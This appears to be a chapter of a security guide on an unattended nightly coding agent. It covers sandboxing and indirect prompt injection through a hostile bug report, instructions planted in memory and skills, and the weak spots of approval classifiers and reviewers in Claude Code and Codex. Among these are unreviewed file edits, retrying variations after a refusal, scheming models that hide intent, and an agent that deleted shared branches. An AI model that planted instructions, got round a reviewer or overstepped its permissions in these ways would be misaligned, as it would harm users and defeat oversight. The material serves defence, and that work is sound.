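### The least access the nightly job needs

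The nightly job runs unattended, so a reasonable design is to run the whole harness in a new virtual machine or strict container each night and keep the tokens outside it. The table shows what the job needs and what the owner can withhold.

| Resource | What the job needs | What the owner can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A fresh copy of one repository | Personal folders, other projects, write access to `billing` |
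| Libraries | Installation before the agent starts | Access to package sites during the run |
| Model provider | One host, with the key added by a proxy | Other accounts with the same provider |
| Linear | Permission to read this team's bugs | Permission to edit or delete them |
| GitHub | Permission to upload a branch and open a draft in one repository | Merging, settings and other repositories |

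If the libraries are already installed, the allowlist needs to include only the model provider, Linear and GitHub. The owner can shorten the list further by having a small program outside the sandbox fetch the top bug and open the pull request. The agent would then need no direct access to Linear or GitHub, and its commands couldn't use either token.

The sandbox can also enforce the rule about the `billing` folder. If the folder is read-only for the whole process, the agent can't edit it even if compaction has dropped the rule from the prompt. But this protects only the copy on disk. An agent with a GitHub token that allows it to upload changes may still be able to change the folder on a branch through GitHub's interface. A check on the finished pull request would catch edits made either way.

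An agent could do other damage with the permissions the GitHub token legitimately gives it. In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches from a shared repository. A network allowlist wouldn't have prevented this if it included the repository's host, which the agent needed to reach anyway. If the code host can't issue a token that allows uploads but not deletions or merges, the owner needs to protect important branches in the repository's settings.

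Private information can leave through the same permitted route. A project often contains a file such as `.env` that holds passwords for testing, and the agent may read it while looking for the bug. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide from an open-source project, says that its layered sandbox doesn't stop an attacker who knows about such a secret and gets the agent to read it. The agent could then put the password, or the customer's details from the complaint, into the pull request description, which anyone can read if the repository is public. Removing secrets from the copy before the run is safer than relying on the agent not to reveal them.

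The agent can also do bad work inside the project folder, and even a correctly configured sandbox would allow it because the job is supposed to write there. The agent might fix the missing row by writing the last row of every spreadsheet twice, or add a library that somebody has tampered with. The automatic tests may miss the fault or run the tampered library on another server. Discarding the virtual machine in the morning removes anything the agent left on it, but the draft pull request stays on GitHub until a person reviews it.

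## How can outside text take over a workflow that writes its own prompts?

The customer's complaint is the first text in the nightly job's session that neither the owner's team nor a software company wrote, so anyone who can submit a complaint can add words to the prompt of an agent that edits the owner's code. *Prompt injection* means planting instructions in outside text to redirect an agent from its user's task. Researchers call it *indirect* when the attacker leaves the text where the agent will read it instead of addressing the agent directly.

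### One stream of text

A program that searches a database can send its command and a customer's words separately, so the database never executes the words. A language model instead receives its whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, and any part can affect the output. Role labels rank the parts, but they are also text in the sequence. Training makes a model likely to follow that ranking but doesn't guarantee it. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, trace prompt injection to this mixing of commands with other text and to the lack of any formally enforced ranking of which text to trust.

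The owner can't tell the model to ignore every instruction in outside text, because the job depends on some of them, and a hostile instruction can look just like a useful one. For example, a good bug report gives the file to open and the button to press, and a library's documentation gives the command to run before the tests.

Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, call such agents "insecure by default" because they read untrusted text, carry on without asking, use add-ons from strangers and have access to files and accounts. Engineers can manage each of these separately, but in combination each makes the others more dangerous. An agent misled by a web page can send someone a file, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would.

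### A hostile bug report

Suppose an attacker sends the owner's company a believable complaint about missing spreadsheet rows. The complaint lists steps for reproducing the fault, one of which is unrelated to it. The complaint sounds serious, so it goes to the top of the list in Linear.

At two o'clock the job fetches the complaint, and every component has worked correctly so far. The model may now treat the attacker's step as part of the diagnosis and output a tool call to read a settings file that holds test passwords. The harness allows the call because the job has permission to read files in this repository. A few steps later, the model could include the passwords in the description of the draft pull request.

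Delegation and compaction can also hide where the instruction came from. A sub-agent would receive it as an assignment, and a summary would restate it in the model's own words, without the surrounding complaint.

Meanwhile the agent may fix the missing row, and the tests may pass. The owner would then find a working fix in the morning and have little reason to suspect anything.

### Instructions that outlast the attack

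The attacker gains more if the agent saves the instruction. A note in memory, a line in the project's instruction file or a change to a job's saved prompt becomes part of every later run, even after someone deletes the complaint that contained the instruction.

In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent follows a planted rule in a later session, after the source of the rule has been removed. In one example, an imported note contained an instruction to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. They then removed the note, kept the agent's memory and asked for a routine summary in a new session. They ran 192 such cases three times each with OpenClaw and Claude Code, using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agent had stored the planted rule, it followed the rule in 59% to 76% of later sessions, depending on the combination of agent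 and model. In about 56% of these sessions, it followed the rule, finished the user's task and showed no odd behaviour such as looping.

These rates are probably higher than an owner would see today, because both models are old, the first session explicitly asked the agent to adopt a convention, and the percentages leave out cases where the agent stored nothing. But the rules did last in a separate test with Claude Code and GPT-5, where the share of agents following a stored rule fell only from 70% to 60% after four unrelated sessions.

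Scheduled runs don't even need a user to ask for something. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, tested Nanobot, a small open-source assistant that wakes on a timer and reads a file of standing tasks, as OpenClaw's original heartbeat did. An attack has to succeed twice:

Pr(success) = Pr(planted) × Pr(fires | planted).

The testers planted each instruction once and then started five new sessions. The table shows how many attacks got into the file and how many took effect in the first and fifth sessions.

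| Model | Task file: planted, of 30 | Fired, 1st → 5th | Memory: planted, of 36 | Fired, 1st → 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 → 1 | 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 → 3 | 8 | 6 → 6 |
| GLM-5 | 12 | 11 → 10 | 9 | 4 → 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17 → 15 | 17 | 11 → 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 23 → 21 | 24 | 16 → 15 |

The models differed widely in how often they let an instruction into the file, but once it was there, most of them acted on it almost every time. The declines for three models are too small to show that the attacks become less effective over time, and there is little reason to expect that, because each session reads the same unchanged file. However, five sessions are a short test, and the memory tests repeated one follow-up request that suited the attack. A user's requests over a real week would vary more.

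A planted instruction can do more damage than an immediate attack, even if it succeeds less often, because it can run repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 23% of the attacks that aimed at harm in the same session, while 10% of attempts to plant an instruction got it into the task file. If each planted instruction caused one harmful action every night for 30 days, each attempt to plant one would lead to an average of three harmful actions (0.10 × 30), compared with 0.23 for an immediate attack.

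Rate limits don't detect this, because a nightly job that copies one extra line into its pull request still runs once a night, at the same hour and for about the same cost. Limits help against attacks that increase the amount of work. Xu and Chen describe one that made an agent use six to seven times as many tokens, which a budget could stop.

*Bad Memory* (2026) reports that models sometimes refused to carry out a planted instruction but left it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model could still act on it. Some agents deleted the planted text or added a security rule, but others moved risky instructions to a more trusted location.

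### Skills from strangers

An owner can also install hostile instructions directly, because skills often come as downloadable packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts. Because many harnesses describe installed skills in the system prompt, a malicious skill can start with more authority than a malicious bug report, and the owner expects the agent to follow the skill.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) processed 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by the security company Snyk, found a much higher rate, with 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or one in 52. The two studies covered different collections and used different methods. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), a technical report on the same 76 cases, counts copies republished under new names separately. Its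 reviewers didn't have time to check every skill their scanner flagged, so the true number could be higher.

Larger percentages usually measure something other than malicious skills. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, cite a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 skills had at least one vulnerability, but a vulnerability may be an honest mistake. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes, drawing on an earlier comparison of scanners, that a skill with no hostile content can still be risky if it gives the agent too much authority.

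Marketplaces try to filter out malicious skills, with limited success. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 620 skills across seven registries. Manual review confirmed 400 as malicious, so more than a third of the flags were false alarms. Three registries that claim to run security checks hosted 262 of the 400. About 90% of the 400 stole data.

The owner of the nightly job can read a skill before installing it and keep that exact version, so its author can't change it later. Reading it takes time, and the owner may still miss something harmful in a long script.

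### Defences that add more text

Some defences try to make the model more cautious with outside text, for example by having the harness label it as untrusted data. When Xu and colleagues labelled Nanobot's stored files this way, the overall success rate of the planted attacks fell from 67% to 48% with Qwen3, from 24% to 12% with GLM-5 and from 17% to 3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nearly all of the improvement came from models writing fewer hostile instructions into the files. The labels seldom stopped instructions already in the files from taking effect.

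A general warning in the system prompt about stored text stopped all planting with Claude, but with Qwen3 the success rate of attacks through memory rose from 53% to 72%. In another test, the agents were told at the start of each session that they could inspect the files and challenge or delete suspicious entries. They deleted nothing in any of the later sessions.

*Screening* uses a separate program to look for hostile text before the model reads it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company's servers check web pages, files and tool outputs for attempts to redirect the agent. If the check finds one, the harness adds a warning to the context. The model still reads the suspicious text and has to act on the warning.

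Screening also depends on recognising the attack. Nous Research's Hermes agent scans text for known patterns before storing it in memory. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the scanner matched none of 89 files containing attacks. Fewer attacks succeeded with Hermes than with Nanobot, but Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models, which became more cautious when Hermes gave them a richer set of tools.

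A scanner that reads only text would also miss instructions in pictures. In one *MemHarmBench* experiment, a seller's image on a test web page contained a request to remember that seller's product and rank it first in future. Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 5.5, later made the choice the attacker wanted in 40% of cases, compared with 2.5% after an ordinary image. The rate was similar, at 42.5%, when the same request appeared as text.

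### Rules in prompts and rules in code

OpenClaw owners can write limits on the agent's behaviour in a file called `SOUL.md`, which the harness adds to the system prompt on every call. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026), which examined OpenClaw's source code in March 2026, calls these rules a "soft constraint" because they work only if the model interprets and follows them. A skilful injection can stop the model from following them. Ge recommends that the harness check permissions in code each time the model requests a tool.

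A rule in the prompt and the attacker's text both influence the model's output, so the attacker's text can override the rule. A check in code runs after the model has produced a tool call, and its result doesn't depend on what the bug report says. If the harness refuses every write to `billing`, an attacker can persuade the model to request one, but the request will fail.

In *ClawKeeper*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a similar ranking. They built three kinds of protection for OpenClaw and rate safety rules written as skills the weakest, partly because an attacker can instruct the agent to remove them. Checks built into OpenClaw's program come next. The strongest, in their view, is a *watcher*, a separate agent that monitors the first from outside and can halt it, because a compromised agent can't easily switch it off. They are assessing their own system, and a watcher that uses a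 language model can also misread what it monitors.

A check written in code can only stop a harmful action that somebody has anticipated and described precisely. "No writes to `billing`" is easy to express in code, but "include nothing in the pull request that the customer would consider private" requires judgement. A check can also rely on bad information. In the version of OpenClaw that Ge examined, for example, skills declared their own permissions, and nothing independent compared the declaration with what the skill did.

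### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Other defences assume that some injections will succeed. One separates the model that reads outside text from the one that acts. In the nightly job, a model with no tools could read the complaint and fill in a short form with the type of fault, the affected feature and the file format, choosing each answer from a fixed list. The agent that edits the code would see only the form, so the attacker could send it a wrong answer but not an instruction. A free-text summary would be less safe because it might repeat the attacker's instruction. But the form discards details that might help the agent find the bug, and the agent will still read other outside text, such as documentation, unless the harness filters that too.

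Narrow permissions, like those in the least-access version of the nightly job, limit the damage no matter what the attacker writes. But the attack in the bug report used only the permissions to read a file and to open a pull request, and the job has to keep both.

The harness can also use a second model to judge whether each action fits the user's request. Ge tested five such judges on 1,081 tool calls. They stopped 93% to 98.5% of hostile calls that came from prompt injection or planted entries in a knowledge base. Malicious skills were harder to stop, and the judges that didn't block too much caught 75% to 94% of them. The attackers in these tests knew nothing about the judge and didn't adjust to it, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

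False alarms are a practical problem. When Ge combined two judges, they stopped about 92% of hostile calls but also blocked between 1.9% and 6.7% of harmless ones. At those rates, a night with sixty harmless calls would have one to four wrong refusals. If one call in a hundred were hostile, more than three quarters of the calls blocked by the best judge that runs on the owner's computer would be harmless.

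This kind of check also needs a trustworthy copy of the request. If an attacker has changed the nightly job's saved prompt, the hostile action matches the request the judge is given. The owner should therefore store the original request where the agent can't edit it.

The same applies to notes and instruction files. The harness can compare them with an approved copy before every run. It can also hold any new note until a person has read it, which Xu and colleagues call a write quarantine. Comparison reliably detects a change but doesn't show whether the change is harmful. A planted rule may read like an ordinary team convention, and the owner of a job that writes notes every night would have to approve them every morning. Making the files read-only avoids that work, but then the agent can't learn from earlier runs.

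### How well do current products resist?

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to attack the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. The testers used 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as stolen data or financial fraud. In the table, auto mode and Auto-review are settings in which an automated reviewer decides on actions in place of the user.

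| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Full Access | 19.03% |

The results are evidence that the three Claude models resist this set of attacks very well. They provide little evidence that auto mode helps, because the Claude models blocked nearly everything without it. Automated review had a clearer benefit in Codex, where it prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that otherwise succeeded.

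Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios, the result is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% on new scenarios of the same kind.

The comparison between the companies is even weaker. The testers had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results, so an attacker who tuned them to Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol might do better. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results in August, and Anthropic acknowledges that the update could change them.

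In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a programmer's response to Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation. He was particularly worried about an outside library whose ordinary-looking setup instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package. The agent has a legitimate reason to follow setup instructions, and he couldn't see how any reviewer that checks actions one at a time would catch the attack.

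Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode that he claims works about 80% of the time. The attack doesn't directly contradict the Trajectory Labs result, because the model never follows instructions planted by the attacker, as Willison (2026) explains in a correction to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Instead, the model takes steps that look reasonable, and files it has downloaded cause hostile code to run. In a few runs, Claude noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

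Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, monitoring and no access to login keys. Willison agrees, and would rather deny an agent access to harmful tools or data than rely on it to detect every attack.

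## Who approves actions when there are too many to read?

The nightly job is allowed to run commands and upload a branch, but whether a particular command is a good idea depends on what the owner wanted. A harness can let a person decide with a *permission prompt*, which shows a proposed action and waits for a yes or no. If the job proposes two hundred actions, the owner must read two hundred requests after two in the morning. Harness makers have therefore looked for ways to ask less often.

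### Five ways to decide

The most cautious arrangement is to ask the user about nearly every action. In what Anthropic calls Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Reviewing these requests takes time and concentration, and the prompts often give the user little information on which to base a decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, doesn't show the code in the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which takes that example from a real incident, attributes 105 of 290 incident reports partly to weak review by the user. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a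 few reports had both problems).

The owner can decide in advance how some actions are handled by writing fixed rules. An *allow* rule lets matching actions through, an *ask* rule forces a prompt, and a *deny* rule blocks the action in every mode. Rules take no time during the run and are predictable, but people tend to write them too broadly. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of these rules covered any command beginning with `python` or `node`. Either program can run arbitrary code, so such a rule permits almost everything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that people at OpenAI also wrote overly broad rules. One settings file there pre-approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections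 off.

A narrow rule can still miss what the owner cares about, because it matches a command, a file path or a web address. "Never commit secrets" is about the contents of a file, and no permission pattern in Claude Code checks those. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security instructions in projects' instruction files with Claude Code's built-in controls. An automated count found the controls could enforce 16.6% of the instructions, but checks by human annotators suggested the true share was well below that.

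Another option is to approve a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a proposal, and the harness normally blocks edits until the user accepts it. The owner of the nightly job would have one page to read, and if the plan began "correct the count in `billing/row_count.py`", they would immediately see the conflict with the other team. But a plan doesn't list every command the agent will run. Accepting it also ends plan mode, and one of the options for accepting it leaves the remaining decisions to a model.

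In Claude Code's auto mode, a model called an *approval classifier* reviews actions automatically. Interactive sessions now usually start in this mode. Each check takes a little time and some tokens, and the classifier sometimes blocks harmless actions and allows harmful ones.

Finally, the user can turn the checks off. In `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code executes almost every action immediately. Deny rules still apply, and a command to delete the user's home directory normally triggers an approval prompt. Anthropic recommends this mode only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access, but a quarter of interactive sessions were starting in it by the summer of 2026.

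### How carefully people read the prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. They could still be reviewing them carefully, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a hundred deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Anthropic contrasts this approval rate with plans, which users reject 39% of the time. Users evidently read plans, but they may reject one just to get a different design, so the rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

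To measure attention more directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic then compared their decisions with the classifier's on the same commands. It published the totals and the number of disagreements, and the other figures below are derived from these by subtraction.

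| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This loss of attention is called *approval fatigue*.

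The study has several limits. Anthropic makes the product and published the results itself. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a wrong approval did them no harm, and a developer might check a command more carefully if it targeted their own database. Each tester received only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people at different points and doesn't show how anyone's attention changed over time. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and the classifier may do much worse on subtle ones.

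People did better in a study with fewer and clearer requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the seven. They had three advantages that a long coding session lacks: the prompts described each action in plain language, the session took about eleven minutes, and more than a third of the requests deserved a refusal.

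Yan also tried asking participants for approval less often. For some, a model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven oversteps, to the person. These participants still approved 46% of the oversteps. Others wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were then asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of the oversteps, the lowest share of the three arrangements.

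Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers more careful with approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could have led them both to hear about more problems and to approve more actions. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote also often approved actions without a close look (61%, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be chance). The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

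A harness that learns from past approvals could make matters worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the pressure to finish, so it doesn't show that the user wants the same decision made automatically.

### How Claude Code's classifier decides

In auto mode, each proposed action goes through these steps.

1. The harness applies the owner's rules, and a matching one usually settles the matter. Claude Code sets aside allow rules as broad as "anything beginning with `python`" while auto mode is on, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the classifier.
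2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, go ahead without review. Anthropic's reason is that people can inspect and undo such edits with version control. Git's settings and Claude Code's own configuration are among the exceptions.
3. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. Its first stage is a fast filter that produces a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
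4. If the filter flags the action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions never reach this slower check.
5. If the slower check also blocks the action, the harness returns the refusal to the agent with a reason. In Anthropic's original design, the refusal includes an instruction to look for a safer method and not to work around the block.
6. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness pauses auto mode and asks the person.

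The default rules block many actions, including downloading a program and running it immediately, merging a pull request that no person has approved, and starting another agent with no approvals or sandbox. A user can authorise some blocked actions in the conversation, but has to be specific. For example, "You can force-push" (overwrite the history of a shared branch) has no effect unless the user names the branch.

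This arrangement would give the owner's rule about the `billing` folder little protection. The classifier treats a limit that the user states in conversation as grounds for blocking, but it finds the limit by rereading the session, so compaction can remove it. Ordinary edits inside the project also skip the classifier. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a limit that has to hold.

### What the classifier doesn't read

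The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's actions, except simple file reads and searches. The harness removes the agent's explanations of its actions because Anthropic wants the classifier to judge the actions themselves. For example, an agent about to delete a branch might write "the user already approved this", which could lead the classifier to allow the deletion even if the user hadn't approved it.

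The harness also removes tool results from what the classifier reads, because that is where hostile outside text enters the session. If a planted instruction leads the agent to try to send passwords to an unfamiliar website, the classifier can block the request without reading that instruction, because the user never asked for the passwords to be sent.

Anthropic tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When it also received the explanations and results, it did worse on a set of real overreaching actions. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest, but it also blocked things users had plainly asked for. A drawback of the chosen design is that if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

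Delegated work needs extra checks because, in a sub-agent's session, the first agent's instruction appears where the user's message would be, so it looks authorised. The classifier reviews the task before the sub-agent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's own words. It then reviews the sub-agent's actions under the usual rules. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and its report, because outside text might have misled the sub-agent. If the classifier finds a problem then, the first agent still receives the report, with a security warning at the top.

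### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic's first published tests, from early 2026, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier. The default is now Sonnet 5.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

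The slower check removes most of the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. These cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's prompt, but the drawbacks of each fix it found outweighed the benefits.

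Suppose a run has 2,000 actions, two of them dangerous. At the published rates, the expected errors are

1,998 × 0.004 ≈ 8 harmless actions blocked

2 × 0.17 = 0.34 dangerous actions allowed.

If the two decisions are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous action gets through is 1 − 0.83², or about 31%. Replacing 17% with the ends of its uncertainty range gives a chance between 17% and 51%. The fast filter alone would have blocked about 170 harmless actions. A person working at the pace of Yan's participants, about eight seconds a prompt, would need almost four and a half hours to review the run. If that person were as alert as Anthropic's testers, an average of 1.7 of the two dangerous actions would still get through.

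The error rates can be far higher on other work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 system-administration requests that were deliberately unclear about the permitted scope or the risk. Auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't review. Among the 160 actions it did review, it allowed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed. The paper presents this as a stress test, and ordinary requests are rarely so ambiguous.

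Their most useful finding is that when the expected command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file, and the classifier never reviewed the edit. Anthropic has since improved the classifier. After work with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, its miss rate on a set of invented attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But the version that *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested in the autumn still doesn't review such file edits.

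### Codex reviews what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's Codex also has a model reviewer, which takes over a smaller part of the user's job. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent works freely inside its sandbox, and the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond it, for example to contact a blocked website or write to a folder outside the project. Turning the reviewer on doesn't enlarge the sandbox.

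Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer method in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

Codex's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. It sees the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, though not its hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. It could therefore check where "job abc123" came from. But the updates and tool results also expose it to persuasive explanations and planted text, which Anthropic deliberately keeps from its classifier.

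On OpenAI's invented test cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of actions caused by three kinds of prompt injection. Anthropic's classifier stopped 83% of a set of real actions, but the two companies used different tests, so these results don't show that the reviewer is more accurate. In the outside injection test, some attacks succeeded against Codex with Auto-review on.

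Actions the sandbox permits get no review, including bad edits to the owner's code. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against *scheming*, in which a model conceals what it is trying to do. Such a model could make its request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### Should a model replace the person?

Whether the classifier is an improvement depends on what it replaces. It is clearly better than no checks, and by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either used the bypass mode or let shell commands run without approval. It also appears to be much better than a tired person clicking "yes". Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

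Anthropic also has evidence from real use, but it is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users had chosen the mode themselves. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that an engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode when he works on production systems. If many users do the same, serious harm would be more common in manual sessions even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

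One objection is that if Claude misreads a request, another Claude model checking the resulting action may misread it too. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) acknowledges a related risk in its own method, that models acting as judges can favour outputs like their own. Anthropic's design reduces the risk that one model persuades the other, but it can't remove errors that both learned in training. Using a checker from another company might help, and is at least possible, since *Shall We Approve?* ran Claude Code's classifier on an OpenAI model. The published tests don't measure how often the agent and the classifier make the same mistake.

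Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily catch what a classifier misses. In the tester study, people stopped only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to catch. Having an equally inattentive person review everything the classifier allowed would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110.

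Another objection is that nobody feels responsible for a decision that a model made. The Gusto engineer rejects this for himself: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." But he can only take responsibility for actions he knows about, and just 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did. Manual approval doesn't solve this either, because a click on the two-hundredth prompt shows who approved the action, but not whether they considered it.

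The objection from rare, severe errors is harder to answer. Willison, who accepts that constant confirmation doesn't work, points out that auto mode still let 11% of the testers' dangerous commands through. Suppose the nightly job takes 60 actions a night and one in 1,000 is dangerous. That makes about 22 dangerous actions a year, and at a 17% miss rate nearly four get through. That may be acceptable if the worst result is a spoiled branch, but not if one of the four deletes the customer database. An average error rate doesn't show how severe the errors are, so the owner has to limit the possible damage separately, with a sandbox and narrow permissions.

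A sensible division lets the classifier handle routine actions and leaves a person to review the few that are serious or hard to reverse. An ask rule does this because it still asks the user for approval in auto mode. Some customers Vorwerck interviewed also keep a person in charge of messages to other people. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### When nobody can answer

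All of these arrangements become stricter or looser in an unattended run.

| Setting | What happens to an action that would need approval |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | The harness refuses it unless an allow rule or the owner's own approval program permits it |
| Claude Code, `dontAsk` mode | The harness refuses it unless an allow rule or the owner's script permits it |
| Claude Code, auto mode | The classifier decides, and the agent carries on after a refusal |
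| Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` mode | Almost everything runs |
| Codex with Auto-review | The reviewer decides, and the harness ends the turn after repeated refusals |
| Codex, approval policy "never" | The agent can't request an exception, so the sandbox's limits apply |

Claude Code's non-interactive runs now start in Manual mode unless the owner chooses another. With no allow rules, a nightly job could read the code but not change it, and the owner would find an explanation instead of a pull request. The scheduler might still list the run as a success.

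The owner could use `dontAsk` mode and write allow rules for the job's normal steps: fetching the bug, editing files, running the tests, uploading a branch and opening a draft. Deny rules would block merges and edits to `billing`. The result is predictable, but the job fails whenever it needs a harmless step the owner didn't foresee. Cloud sessions ignore this mode when it is set in a settings file.

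Auto mode needs fewer rules. By default, it lets the agent upload to the repository it is working in and open a pull request that matches the request, but it blocks unapproved merges. The owner would still need the deny rule for `billing`.

The main weakness of auto mode at night is that an agent may respond to a refusal by trying a variation of the same bad idea. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another path when a request fails. Often the owner wants this, and in OpenAI's internal use Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals it received. But if each variation of a bad idea had an independent 17% chance of passing the classifier, the chance that at least one passed would be 43% after three attempts and 84% after ten. In practice, the classifier may refuse them all for the same reason.

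When a person is present, Claude Code limits this by asking them after three refusals in a row. Anthropic's original design ended an unattended run at that point, but according to the current documentation, the agent now keeps working without running the refused action. Codex interrupts the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. This may leave the bug unfixed until morning, but it stops the agent from spending the rest of the night looking for a version of the action that the reviewer will approve.

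## Why did agents in closed test environments reach real systems in 2026?

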